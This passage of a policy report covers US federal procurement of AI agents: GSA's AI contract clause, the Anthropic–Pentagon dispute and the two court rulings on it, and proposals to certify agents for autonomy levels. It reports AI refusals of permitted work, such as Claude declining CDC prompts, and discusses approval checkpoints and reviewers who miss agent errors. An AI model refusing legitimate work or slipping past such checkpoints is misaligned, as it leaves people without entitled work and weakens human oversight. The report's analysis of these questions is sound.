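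| Testing by the government | At any time, with its own benchmarks | Kept | Kept | Can show that an autonomy level is too high |
| Suspension | Until the supplier resolves performance issues | Same | At any time | Stops the agent altogether |
| Flowdown | Contractor answers for every AI provider it uses | Separate terms for four supply-chain roles | Subcontractors that handle government data | Narrows which outside services the agent can use |

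The October clause covers "agentic systems" by name, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It applies where an LLM is a material feature of the product and government data goes into or comes out of the LLM. The benefits agent qualifies if a federal agency buys it through GSA.

### The licence and the ban on refusals

The March draft gave the government an irrevocable licence, for the length of the contract, to use an AI system for any lawful government purpose and to connect it to government systems. It also barred the AI system from refusing to produce "data outputs" on the basis of the supplier's discretionary policies. GSA defined data outputs to include any "action produced by the AI System", so the ban covered an agent's actions as well as a chatbot's answers.

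Under the March draft, suppliers would have had no say in how much autonomy an agent gets, because the clause overrode any conflicting commercial terms. If a supplier's acceptable use policy required a caseworker to approve every rejection of a benefit claim, the agency could still have run the agent at level 5, provided that was lawful. It could also have connected the agent to the payment system against the supplier's advice.

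GSA said the ban did not require suppliers to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The ban would therefore have covered filters and instructions placed around the model, but it is unclear how it would have applied if the model itself had learned to refuse. The agency and the supplier could agree to revise the licence and the ban in an individual order, but not the oversight duty, which suggests that GSA considered oversight more basic.

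There is a reasonable case for the broad licence. An elected government, unlike a software company, is accountable for how it decides benefit claims, and an office with thousands of pending claims cannot have its supplier change the permitted uses halfway through a contract. But "lawful" is a low standard for agents. American federal rules do not generally require a person to approve an automated decision beforehand, so the supplier's policy may be the only rule that does. The supplier may also know of failures that the agency has never seen.

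GSA removed both terms in June, and Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* also notes the removal of the ban. The June licence covered only the purposes defined in the contract or order and commercially available features. FedScoop's account of the changes between June and October doesn't mention either term returning. The final clause still overrides conflicting commercial agreements, as Mondaq points out, so a supplier can't use its terms of service to escape the audit trail or the government's right to suspend the system.

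How much the agency may do with the agent now depends heavily on how the agency words its order. If the order describes a system that "assists caseworkers", the supplier has good grounds to object to the agent rejecting claims without a caseworker involved. Those grounds are weaker if the order describes a system that "decides and pays claims".

### Did the duty to summarise an agent's steps survive?

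The March duty to summarise an agent's intermediate steps remained in June but was narrower. In March, a system that used reasoning, retrieval or agentic processes had to summarise its actions and decision points, explain which model it had sent a task to and why, and identify its sources with links and excerpts. In June, according to Pullin and colleagues, the LLM had to be able to summarise its reasoning from input to output.

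According to MeriTalk, the October clause requires the system to provide a summary of the steps it records. The agency must be able to read the summary in the user interface, if there is one, and through an audit trail that other software can query. The clause specifies that the summary is not an explanation of the model's internal reasoning.

Suppose the benefits agent asks a claimant for a document three times and then closes her claim. If the system recorded those steps, the agency could see the three letters, their dates, and the closure. It might not learn why the agent sent a third letter instead of calling a caseworker, but the agent's own explanation would be weaker evidence than a record of the letters it sent and the registers it consulted.

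The more serious weakness is that the duty to summarise covers only the steps a system records, so a supplier that records few steps has little to summarise. Mondaq also reports that GSA removed metadata and logs from the definition of data outputs, which the government owns. Some logs may still be protected as "government usage context", a new category for records that reveal how the government works. The agency's order should therefore list the steps the agent must record and give the agency the right to export those records.

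The oversight duty has a similar gap. The supplier must provide means for a person to intervene, but the agency need not use them. For example, a supplier could deliver an agent with an approval checkpoint before every payment, and the agency could switch off the checkpoint without breaching the clause. M-25-21 would still require suitable oversight if the use is high-impact.

### Notice, testing and suspension

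The supplier must report within seven days a material change that significantly weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, increases bias, or makes the system's output worse. An update that makes the benefits agent ask for help less often would arguably weaken a behavioural constraint. This requirement is the closest the clause comes to regulating how autonomously a model behaves. However, an agent that decides 2,000 claims each working day could decide 10,000 before the agency hears of the problem, and in the March and June drafts the seven days began only when the supplier identified the change.

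According to Legal 500, a supplier must give the agency 30 days' written notice before it adds or replaces an LLM. The agency could use that month to run old claims through the new model and compare the results. If the model's developer withdraws the old model, however, the supplier need only tell the agency within five business days of learning about it.

The government may also run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factors it chooses. For example, the agency could submit invented claims with known answers and count how many the agent gets wrong, or how often it pays when it should have stopped for approval. Such tests avoid the fatigue that makes human review unreliable. But the clause doesn't require agencies to test, and somebody has to write good test cases.

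In October, GSA broadened the right to suspend by dropping the link to performance problems. An agency can now stop the agent because of a rumour, a lawsuit or a change of policy. But an office that has moved its caseworkers to other jobs would have nobody to decide the next day's claims, so the right is most useful to an agency that still has people who can do the work.

The data rules limit what an agent may do more directly. Government data must generally stay in agreed premises or in cloud services authorised by FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud products. A benefits agent therefore may not send a tenancy agreement to a translation service it finds online unless the contracting officer has consented in writing. Flowdown adds a further limit, because a subcontractor that runs AI on claim files must also accept the clause's terms. In practice the agent can use only services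 approved in advance, though it may use those without asking.

### What vendors, scholars and civil-liberties groups wanted

GSA released the March draft through a routine update of its schedule contracts and at first allowed little time for comment, as Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) describes. Contractors objected to the draft's scope, its ban on foreign AI components and its unlimited licence. GSA extended the deadline, rewrote the clause and published the June draft in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

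The June draft satisfied some of these critics. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but called the flowdown duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers may not know that a federal contractor is using them. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the "unbiased AI principles". The June draft was stricter on those principles than the March draft, requiring suppliers to "ensure" compliance rather than make commercial efforts.

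GSA relaxed many of these terms after receiving more than 75 comments over the summer. Nvidia had argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the October clause passes obligations down only to subcontractors that handle government data. It also exempts fully open models, which publish their training data and code as well as their weights, from the flowdown of foreign-control terms, but it does not exempt open-weight models. Suppliers now need only make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. The June draft already provided for a cap on what a supplier pays to remove its system after a termination for cause, and the October clause sets that cap at 25% of the affected order.

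Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, collected reactions to the final text. The title comes from Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, who was relieved that most of the "unbiased AI" language was gone. She called the requirement technically and contractually unworkable. GSA also adopted a test close to hers for deciding which records of government use need protection. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, saw many improvements but thought several terms could still keep companies out of the government market.

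Civil-liberties groups were concerned about political pressure on suppliers. The Center for Democracy and Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation had signed a joint letter against the "unbiased AI" terms. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center later called the clause a significant improvement, though he thought an official could still use the words "accuracy" and "objectivity" to push a vendor towards a political agenda. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation was uneasy that the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a term nobody has defined. Procurement is useful for setting safety conditions because it is fast, but that speed also lets a government impose political conditions before a legislature has discussed them.

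These reactions were mostly about data, ideology and cost. The duties most relevant to agents drew much less public argument, even as GSA weakened them by replacing a plain duty to provide oversight with a duty to use "commercially reasonable means".

The clause's history counts against the argument that government purchasing sets market norms. Between March and October, GSA moved towards the terms that AI companies already offered. In June it accepted commercially available features and a cap on removal costs, and in October it accepted a reasonable-efforts standard. The federal government is such a large buyer that it can probably still make audit trails and notice of model changes more common, but it has not shown that it can make suppliers sell something they don't want to sell.

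### Europe, Britain and the American states

The European Union leaves more to the individual buyer. In March 2025, a group of public buyers supported by the European Commission published updated voluntary model contract clauses for AI, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The full version turns the AI Act's requirements on human oversight, logging, documentation and accuracy into promises that the supplier makes to the agency. A benefits agency that buys an agent in 2026 can therefore impose these requirements by contract before the Act's postponed duties take effect.

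Britain relies mainly on guidance. The government's AI Playbook, published in February 2025, advises officials to keep meaningful human control at the right stages. The government's procurement policy note on AI deals mostly with suppliers that use AI to write their bids. Neither gives a benefits office a standard contract term on what an agent may do without approval, so the office has to write its own.

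American states have started by requiring disclosure. California requires bidders to declare any generative AI in the products they offer, and its departments must assess the risks before they buy. A single county has little leverage over a large AI company, so San José helped start the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies, in 2023. The coalition shares a template vendor agreement and a fact sheet for suppliers to fill in, so a small benefits office can ask for the same terms as a large one.

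## What happens when a military buyer wants fewer limits than the developer will accept?

GSA dropped its demand for a licence covering any lawful government purpose after contractors objected. The Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) made a similar demand and did not drop it. When Anthropic refused, the department banned the company's model, Claude, from its own systems and from other contractors' defence work. Two federal courts have since reached opposite conclusions about whether such a ban is legal.

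### From a contract to a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes what happened next, and the two sides dispute little of it. The usage terms for the military were already looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

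The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the later of the two rulings, describes what autonomous warfare with Claude could involve. The model would identify an object as a military target, determine that it met the criteria for an attack, and launch the weapon. That is level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, for an agent whose scope of action includes weapons. Anthropic's restriction on autonomous warfare in effect capped an armed agent at level 4, where a person approves each strike. The surveillance restriction applied at every level, however closely people supervised the agent.

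In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in emails that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and that surveillance law had been written without AI in mind. On 9 January 2026, while the emails continued, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the Pentagon's demand department policy by ordering "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

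Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second implies that national security depends on it. Amodei announced on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

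The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The formal designations followed on 3 March under two statutes, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

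### What "lawful" leaves open

"Any lawful use" still has limits, because the military has its own rules for autonomous weapons. The main one is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Autonomous weapons must pass realistic tests, and senior officials must approve most of them before development and again before use. The law of armed conflict also requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians.

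But the directive does not require a person to approve each strike. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention, and it sets out how the Pentagon may acquire one. "Appropriate" has no fixed meaning, so a commander might exercise enough judgment by deciding where and when to switch the weapon on and what kinds of target it may attack. Certain supervised defensive weapons, such as those that intercept incoming missiles, don't need the senior approval, and the deputy secretary can waive it for other weapons when there is an urgent military need. An armed agent at level 5 can therefore be lawful.

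The directive is also the Pentagon's own policy, so the department can revise it without a vote in Congress. A supplier that agrees to "any lawful use" is therefore agreeing in advance to whatever the next version allows. The buyer then decides how autonomous the agent is, within the law, and for weapons the buyer also writes much of the detailed policy.

The same problem arises with surveillance, where the law has gaps. American agencies can often buy location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. Analysts could never read all of it, but a large number of agents could combine it with other records into a profile of almost anyone, and every purchase might be legal. This was roughly Amodei's objection. A statute could close the gap, but until then a "lawful use" standard permits such profiling.

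The negotiators evidently understood how much the wording mattered. In an email of 4 March, reproduced in thezvi's commentary *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*, the only change Michael still required was to replace "only as permitted under" with "in accordance with". The first phrase arguably requires a law that permits the activity, while the second requires only that no law forbids it, so the change would allow an agent to act where no law addresses the activity.

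### What other developers accepted

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, that none of them had ever raised such concerns, and that none would ever hold a veto over the department. OpenAI reached its own agreement on the night of Hegseth's first announcement, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*.

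The part of the contract that OpenAI published permits use for all lawful purposes and states that the system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This clause adds little to the Pentagon's existing restrictions, because Directive 3000.09 calls for appropriate human judgment but does not require human control of every strike. After criticism, OpenAI announced further wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

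The company said it had red lines much like Anthropic's and would protect them in other ways. Its models would run only in the cloud and not on weapons, it would keep control of its safety filters, and its own security-cleared staff would stay involved. Running only in the cloud is a real limit, since a drone that lost its connection would also lose the model, but it would not stop a model in a data centre from choosing targets for a connected drone. Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, though he was writing about a rival, hours after the Pentagon had said it would cut ties with his company.

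Google had fewer limits to give up because in February 2025 it had removed from its AI principles a promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Its Gemini model launched on GenAI.mil that December. According to press reports from April 2026, Google accepted "any lawful government purpose" for classified work. The reported contract includes a statement that the AI is not intended for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight, which is much weaker than a prohibition, and it gives Google no right to veto lawful military decisions. Elon Musk's xAI reportedly accepted the lawful-use standard as well.

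The Pentagon could therefore replace Claude, which weakens the claim that it had no alternative to Anthropic's terms. It also means that Anthropic's refusal by itself kept only Claude out of autonomous weapons, not AI in general.

### The commander's case and the supplier's

A commander needs to know beforehand what a tool will do. If an air-defence system depends on a model that declines to act when missiles are approaching, people may die before anyone finds out why. Thayer (2026) argues that a vendor of mission-critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer made the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for a policy institute allied with the administration, and also filed a brief supporting the Pentagon. The democratic argument for GSA's broad licence applies here too, since voters can remove a government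 that misuses force but not the head of an AI company.

Two incidents made the worry more concrete. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In December 2025, according to Michael, Anthropic's leaders suggested that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to a red line. If his account is accurate, no commander could sensibly rely on that arrangement when planning.

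There is less evidence that Claude would fail in this way. The health agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has a monitoring safeguard that records risk scores but cannot intervene. Anthropic cannot see those scores or the military's prompts, and it cannot alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. The customer promised to follow the usage policy, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. The Pentagon and its contractors also test each new model before they approve it.

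Testing cannot cover every situation in a war, so a commander may still reasonably fear an unexpected refusal. But that fear applies to every large language model. The government conceded in the San Francisco case that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

Anthropic's case for its limits was partly technical. Amodei wrote that they came from understanding the models' behavior, including edge cases and failure modes, and not from second-guessing how the military conducts operations. This argument supports the weapons restriction better than the surveillance one, which also rested on a view about what governments should do to their citizens. Errors matter more with weapons than in a benefits office because a strike, unlike a rejected claim, cannot be reversed. But the buyer cannot easily tell whether a restriction reflects a technical finding or the company's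 politics, since the company holds most of the evidence.

Both sides could have had what they needed if they had stopped working together. The Pentagon was free to choose another vendor, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help move its work off Claude. The lawsuits were about what else the government may do to a supplier that refuses its terms.

### San Francisco: an adversary must mean harm

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two statutes, and challenges under one of them can go only to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. The challenge under the other statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. She suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August.

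Section 3252 lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems. It covers the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage such a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts and hacks. Under that reading, Anthropic's restrictions did not qualify because the company had stated them openly in a contract. Lin also said that asking probing questions or insisting stubbornly on its terms does not make a vendor an adversary.

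The Pentagon's explanation had also changed. In March, Michael said that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. Once it was clear that the company lacked the access to do so, the government argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future model before delivering it. Lin found no basis for this suspicion and concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext. The procedure was also faulty. The regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with the company. The record contained no discussion of less intrusive measures.

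In addition to her ruling on the statute, Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic in violation of the First Amendment. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech, but Lin held that it had not proved this. The restrictions had been in place for two years without a recorded security concern, and the government threatened the designation only after the dispute became public. Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for the increased risk.

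The government replied that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and that officials acted only when the company refused a contract term. This is a fair point about the exclusion from military systems, since the refusal and the public criticism came so close together, but it does not explain the wider measures well. A disagreement about weapons gives the Treasury no reason to drop Claude, and the government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order to cut all commercial ties.

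The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also found that Anthropic should have received notice before the measures took effect. Anthropic lost one claim, that the president had exceeded his powers. The ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy from the company.

### Washington: what "manipulate" means

The second statute is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, whose key provision is 41 U.S.C. 4713. Its definition resembles the older one but is wider in two places. The risk may come from "any person", not only an adversary, and the list of acts ends with "otherwise manipulate" instead of "otherwise subvert". The acts must target the design, operation or another aspect of a product "so as to surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how it works.

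On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, gave the verbs their dictionary meanings. To manipulate is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and to deny is to decline to grant or allow, according to the account of the ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case. On the majority's reading, neither word implies a bad motive. The majority reasoned that Anthropic arranges Claude's design when it trains the model, and that the training makes Claude decline some tasks. The company therefore fell within the definition whatever its motives. The majority had no reason to doubt its "noble intentions", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)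 reported.

The contract alone would not have supported this argument, which also depended on Anthropic being, in Katsas's words, "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). The majority relied on the earlier refusals and on a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. Lin had given both incidents much less weight. In her account, an unnamed executive had questioned the overseas use, but nobody at Anthropic tried to stop it, and Amodei confirmed before the designation that the company had no objection. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found it enough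 that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Reading the statute's verbs together and in light of the legislative history, she took them to describe "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She objected that, under the majority's definition, any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation as soon as the department finds that restriction unreasonable. The contractor would then have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being officially designated a threat to national security.

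The wording partly supports each side. Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the acts, which would be odd if all of them already required malice, and it chose "any person" although the older statute said "an adversary". But "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage, and readers normally take such a phrase to cover similar acts. The majority's definition is also extremely wide, since every software company designs its product to block certain actions, such as opening a file without a password. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that Congress's words describe different threats from the ones the majority found in the dictionary.

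| | San Francisco, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Last act on the list | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Bad intent | Required | Not required |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | Too late | Prompt, with a fair chance to respond |
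| Outcome | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Designation stands |

The different statutes explain only part of the courts' disagreement. The D.C. Circuit did not dispute that section 3252 requires a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) points out. But the courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted, even though they considered largely the same events, and the statutes' wording does not explain that. The D.C. Circuit asked only whether the secretary's judgment was reasonable, and it resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was involved. Lin also accepted that the government deserved deference, but concluded that its stated reasons were not the real ones.

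### What the ruling means for an agent's built-in limits

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could apply to much more than weapons. Developers train agents to pause before risky actions, and under the majority's definitions those pauses also count as refusals arranged by the developer. OpenAI's safety filters seem to fit the definitions too, perhaps even better, because OpenAI says it controls them while the model is in use, and Anthropic has no such control over Claude Gov.

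The statute also requires the head of an agency to find in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. A benefits agency could hardly make that case against a supplier whose agent requires a caseworker's signature before it pays. A military buyer might be able to make it if the agent requires similar approval before ordering ammunition or assigning aircraft. Developers that want defence work now have a reason to leave out these approval steps, or at least to let the customer switch them off.

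For now the Pentagon can bar Claude from its systems and from its contractors' defence work, while the rest of the government can use it. Steptoe noted in October that the Pentagon had still not posted the formal exclusion order needed to apply the defence ban broadly. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* nevertheless advises contractors to treat the restrictions as active.

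On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Anthropic argues that the ruling turns a statute aimed at hostile foreign actors against ordinary government contractors, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Its main argument, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, is that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance. That is hard to accept, because the definition at issue could cover most software suppliers. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on a small sample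 of three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings for the executive.

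## Can an agent be certified for a given level of autonomy?

In the dispute over Claude and autonomous weapons, Anthropic held most of the evidence on what its model could do reliably, and the Pentagon had no neutral party to ask. Certification could provide one, because a certificate is a third party's written finding that a system or organisation meets stated requirements. A buyer can rely on it without repeating the tests. A certificate of autonomy would confirm that an agent works acceptably up to a given level on the five-level scale and does not exceed it.

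Certifying an agent for a given level of autonomy is so far only a proposal. Existing standards and schemes for agents mostly cover security, identity or management. Regulators have more experience with staged permits for cars and medical software, which allow a system to do more as it builds a good record, but those systems do much narrower jobs than a general office agent.

### What a certificate can attach to

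A certifier could examine the underlying model, the whole agent including its tools and harness, one deployment of that agent, or the organisation that builds or runs the agent.

| Certificate covers | Who would apply | What it could show about the benefits agent | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The model's developer | The model tends to pause when instructions are ambiguous | Tools, permissions and approval settings |
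| Assembled system | The software company | The agent halts before every payment in the tested configuration | Settings the agency changes later |
| Deployment | The agency | The agent and the caseworkers together make few enough errors on this agency's claims | Other agencies' claims and staff |
| Organisation | The company or the agency | Somebody assesses risks, keeps records and follows up complaints | Whether the agent decides claims correctly |

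Certifying the model costs the least per user, since thousands of agents may run on one model, but it cannot establish how autonomous each agent is. Autonomy depends largely on the deployment, because an agency can switch off a checkpoint that the supplier built in. But certifying each deployment would mean fifty examinations if fifty agencies bought the same agent. A reasonable compromise would be to certify the assembled system with a list of permitted settings, then do a shorter check at each agency.

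The choice also affects how easily a supplier can avoid scrutiny. A company could seek separate certificates for a document reader and a payment tool that are each harmless alone but together decide claims. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems block a similar tactic under the AI Act by treating linked systems, including agents that coordinate their actions, as a single system if their combined purpose is high-risk.

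### How an autonomy certificate would work

Feng and colleagues propose certifying an agent with fixed technical specifications (its model, prompts and tools) in a stated operating environment. The developer would apply to a certifier, which could be a government body such as Britain's AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as METR, or a company. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent, deployed privately for testing, along with an "autonomy case". This is a structured argument from evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level of autonomy and no higher, similar to a safety case, which argues that a system is safe in a given context.

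The certifier then runs its own private tests. If the agent behaves as the autonomy case claims, the certifier issues a certificate for that level. Otherwise it asks the developer to revise the agent, the case or both.

Feng and colleagues call their test for an agent's level an "assisted evaluation". An agent that reaches the success threshold without help is at level 5. If it falls short, a standby user, either a person or another AI, helps it, first by approving or rejecting its actions (level 4), then by also answering questions and giving advice (level 3), and so on down the scale. The tester works out the level from a log of the help given. Finding that an agent is at level 1 takes five rounds, so the tester can save money by starting at the expected level and moving up or down.

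The certificate sets the highest level of autonomy at which the agent may operate. It is stored with the agent's metadata, where developers and other agents can read it before they hand over a task. It lapses when the agent's specifications or environment change, for example when the agent gains a tool that can manipulate a database. The developer must then repeat the procedure, although a minor update should take less time.

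In this procedure, the autonomy case concerns whether the agent stops for a person, while the assisted evaluation measures how much help it needs. The evaluation gives a low autonomy level to an error-prone agent that runs unattended. That level is misleading as a description of the agent's behaviour, but it makes sense as a limit on what its owner may allow, because an agent that needs an approver to reach T should not run without one. The proposal would be clearer if the assisted evaluation set the maximum level and the autonomy case showed that the agent stays within it.

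Some pauses are easier to verify than others. Safin and Balta distinguish checkpoints, which halt the agent at a fixed step regardless of its output, from escalations, where the agent itself stops because it is unsure or has reached the limit of its authority. A certifier can confirm a checkpoint by inspecting the software and trying to bypass it. The certifier can only test escalations on a sample of cases, and an agent that confidently misreads a claim will not escalate it. A level 3 certificate depends on the agent consulting the caseworker at the right moments, so it would be harder to verify than a level 4 certificate based on checkpoints, even though level 3 allows less autonomy.

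### A certificate for the benefits agent

Suppose the software company applies for a certificate for the benefits agent. The certifier tests the agent on 1,000 closed claims that have settled answers and that the company has never seen, and requires 98% of decisions to be correct. The agent decides 940 correctly by itself, so it fails at level 5. An approver then reviews each decision in a second round. If she catches 45 of the 60 errors, 985 decisions are correct and the agent qualifies for level 4.

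The result depends heavily on the approver. If she catches half of the errors, 970 decisions are right and the agent fails. At the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's study of coding agents, about 948 would be right, barely better than with no approver. A certifier's tester is probably rested and knows that the errors matter, while a caseworker in her third hour of approvals may be tired and inattentive. The certifier should therefore test the agent with the agency's own staff, at the pace they would really work. The approver's effect on the result is a strong argument for certifying the deployment as well as the product.

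A single level is also a poor fit for this agent. If the agent is allowed to send reminder letters at level 5, a certificate with one maximum level would have to permit level 5 for every action, including unattended payments. A useful certificate would set a level for each type of action.

| Action | Highest level | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder letters | 5 | After two reminders, the claim goes to a caseworker |
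| Payments | 4 | Checkpoint before the payment system, with an upper limit on the sum |
| Rejections, including closing a claim over missing documents | 3 | The agent consults a caseworker on disputed facts, and she takes the decision |
| Using a new register or tool | None | The company must renew the certificate first |

If the supplier replaced the model, the certificate would lapse and the caseworkers would have to take back some of the work. A federal agency that buys through GSA gets 30 days' notice of a new model. That is probably enough time to rerun the 1,000 claims, but not to repeat the round with caseworkers as well.

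### What NIST has published

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its agent initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists its aims as industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research into agent security and identity. The resulting guidelines will be voluntary, but the law firm Pillsbury expects them to influence procurement requirements and possibly bank supervision, because many organisations already base their AI governance on NIST's earlier risk framework.

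The most developed part of this work concerns identity and authorisation, meaning how a computer system establishes which agent is acting, for whom and with what permission. In the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), NIST asked how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions. NIST received more than 600 responses.

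NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post that draws on those responses, describes people lending agents their passwords. If the caseworker lends the benefits agent her login, a wrong payment by the agent is recorded as hers. The post recommends giving each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials that cover only the current task. It also warns that too many requests for human approval cause fatigue.

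In October, NIST's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) then set out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should be traceable to whoever launched it and have minimal, temporary and revocable access. People should be involved when the stakes are higher. The limits on what an agent may do should be separate from the agent's decisions about what to try, and its actions should be logged in a record it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle, and it has not yet published its practice guide.

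NIST has not defined autonomy levels in this work and does not certify agents, but an autonomy certificate would need this kind of identity system. A cap on payments is hard to enforce if nobody can tell which agent made a payment, or if the agent can borrow a credential with wider access. With unique, revocable credentials, the payment system could automatically refuse an agent whose certificate had lapsed. Automatic refusal matters because agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, as participants warned in a NIST workshop covered in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

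### Europe's late standards

The European Union has a more formal system. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a harmonised standard and, if it is satisfactory, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows the standard, its system is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the AI Act. For a benefits agent, this procedure normally involves no independent certifier.

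The Commission asked for the AI standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. In May 2026 Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* reported that the full set was not expected until late 2026. The first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, covers quality management in the provider's organisation, not the agent itself. On 27 November 2026 European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, asked the Commission to be more transparent in developing the standards, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

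Even a complete set of standards would probably not produce autonomy certificates. Article 14 of the AI Act prescribes no autonomy level, so a standard that follows it would contain no level to certify. Companies also cannot use the standards to avoid the strict rules for high-risk systems. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* explains that AI in a regulated product remains high-risk even if the manufacturer has applied harmonised standards and checked its own compliance.

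### What private certificates test

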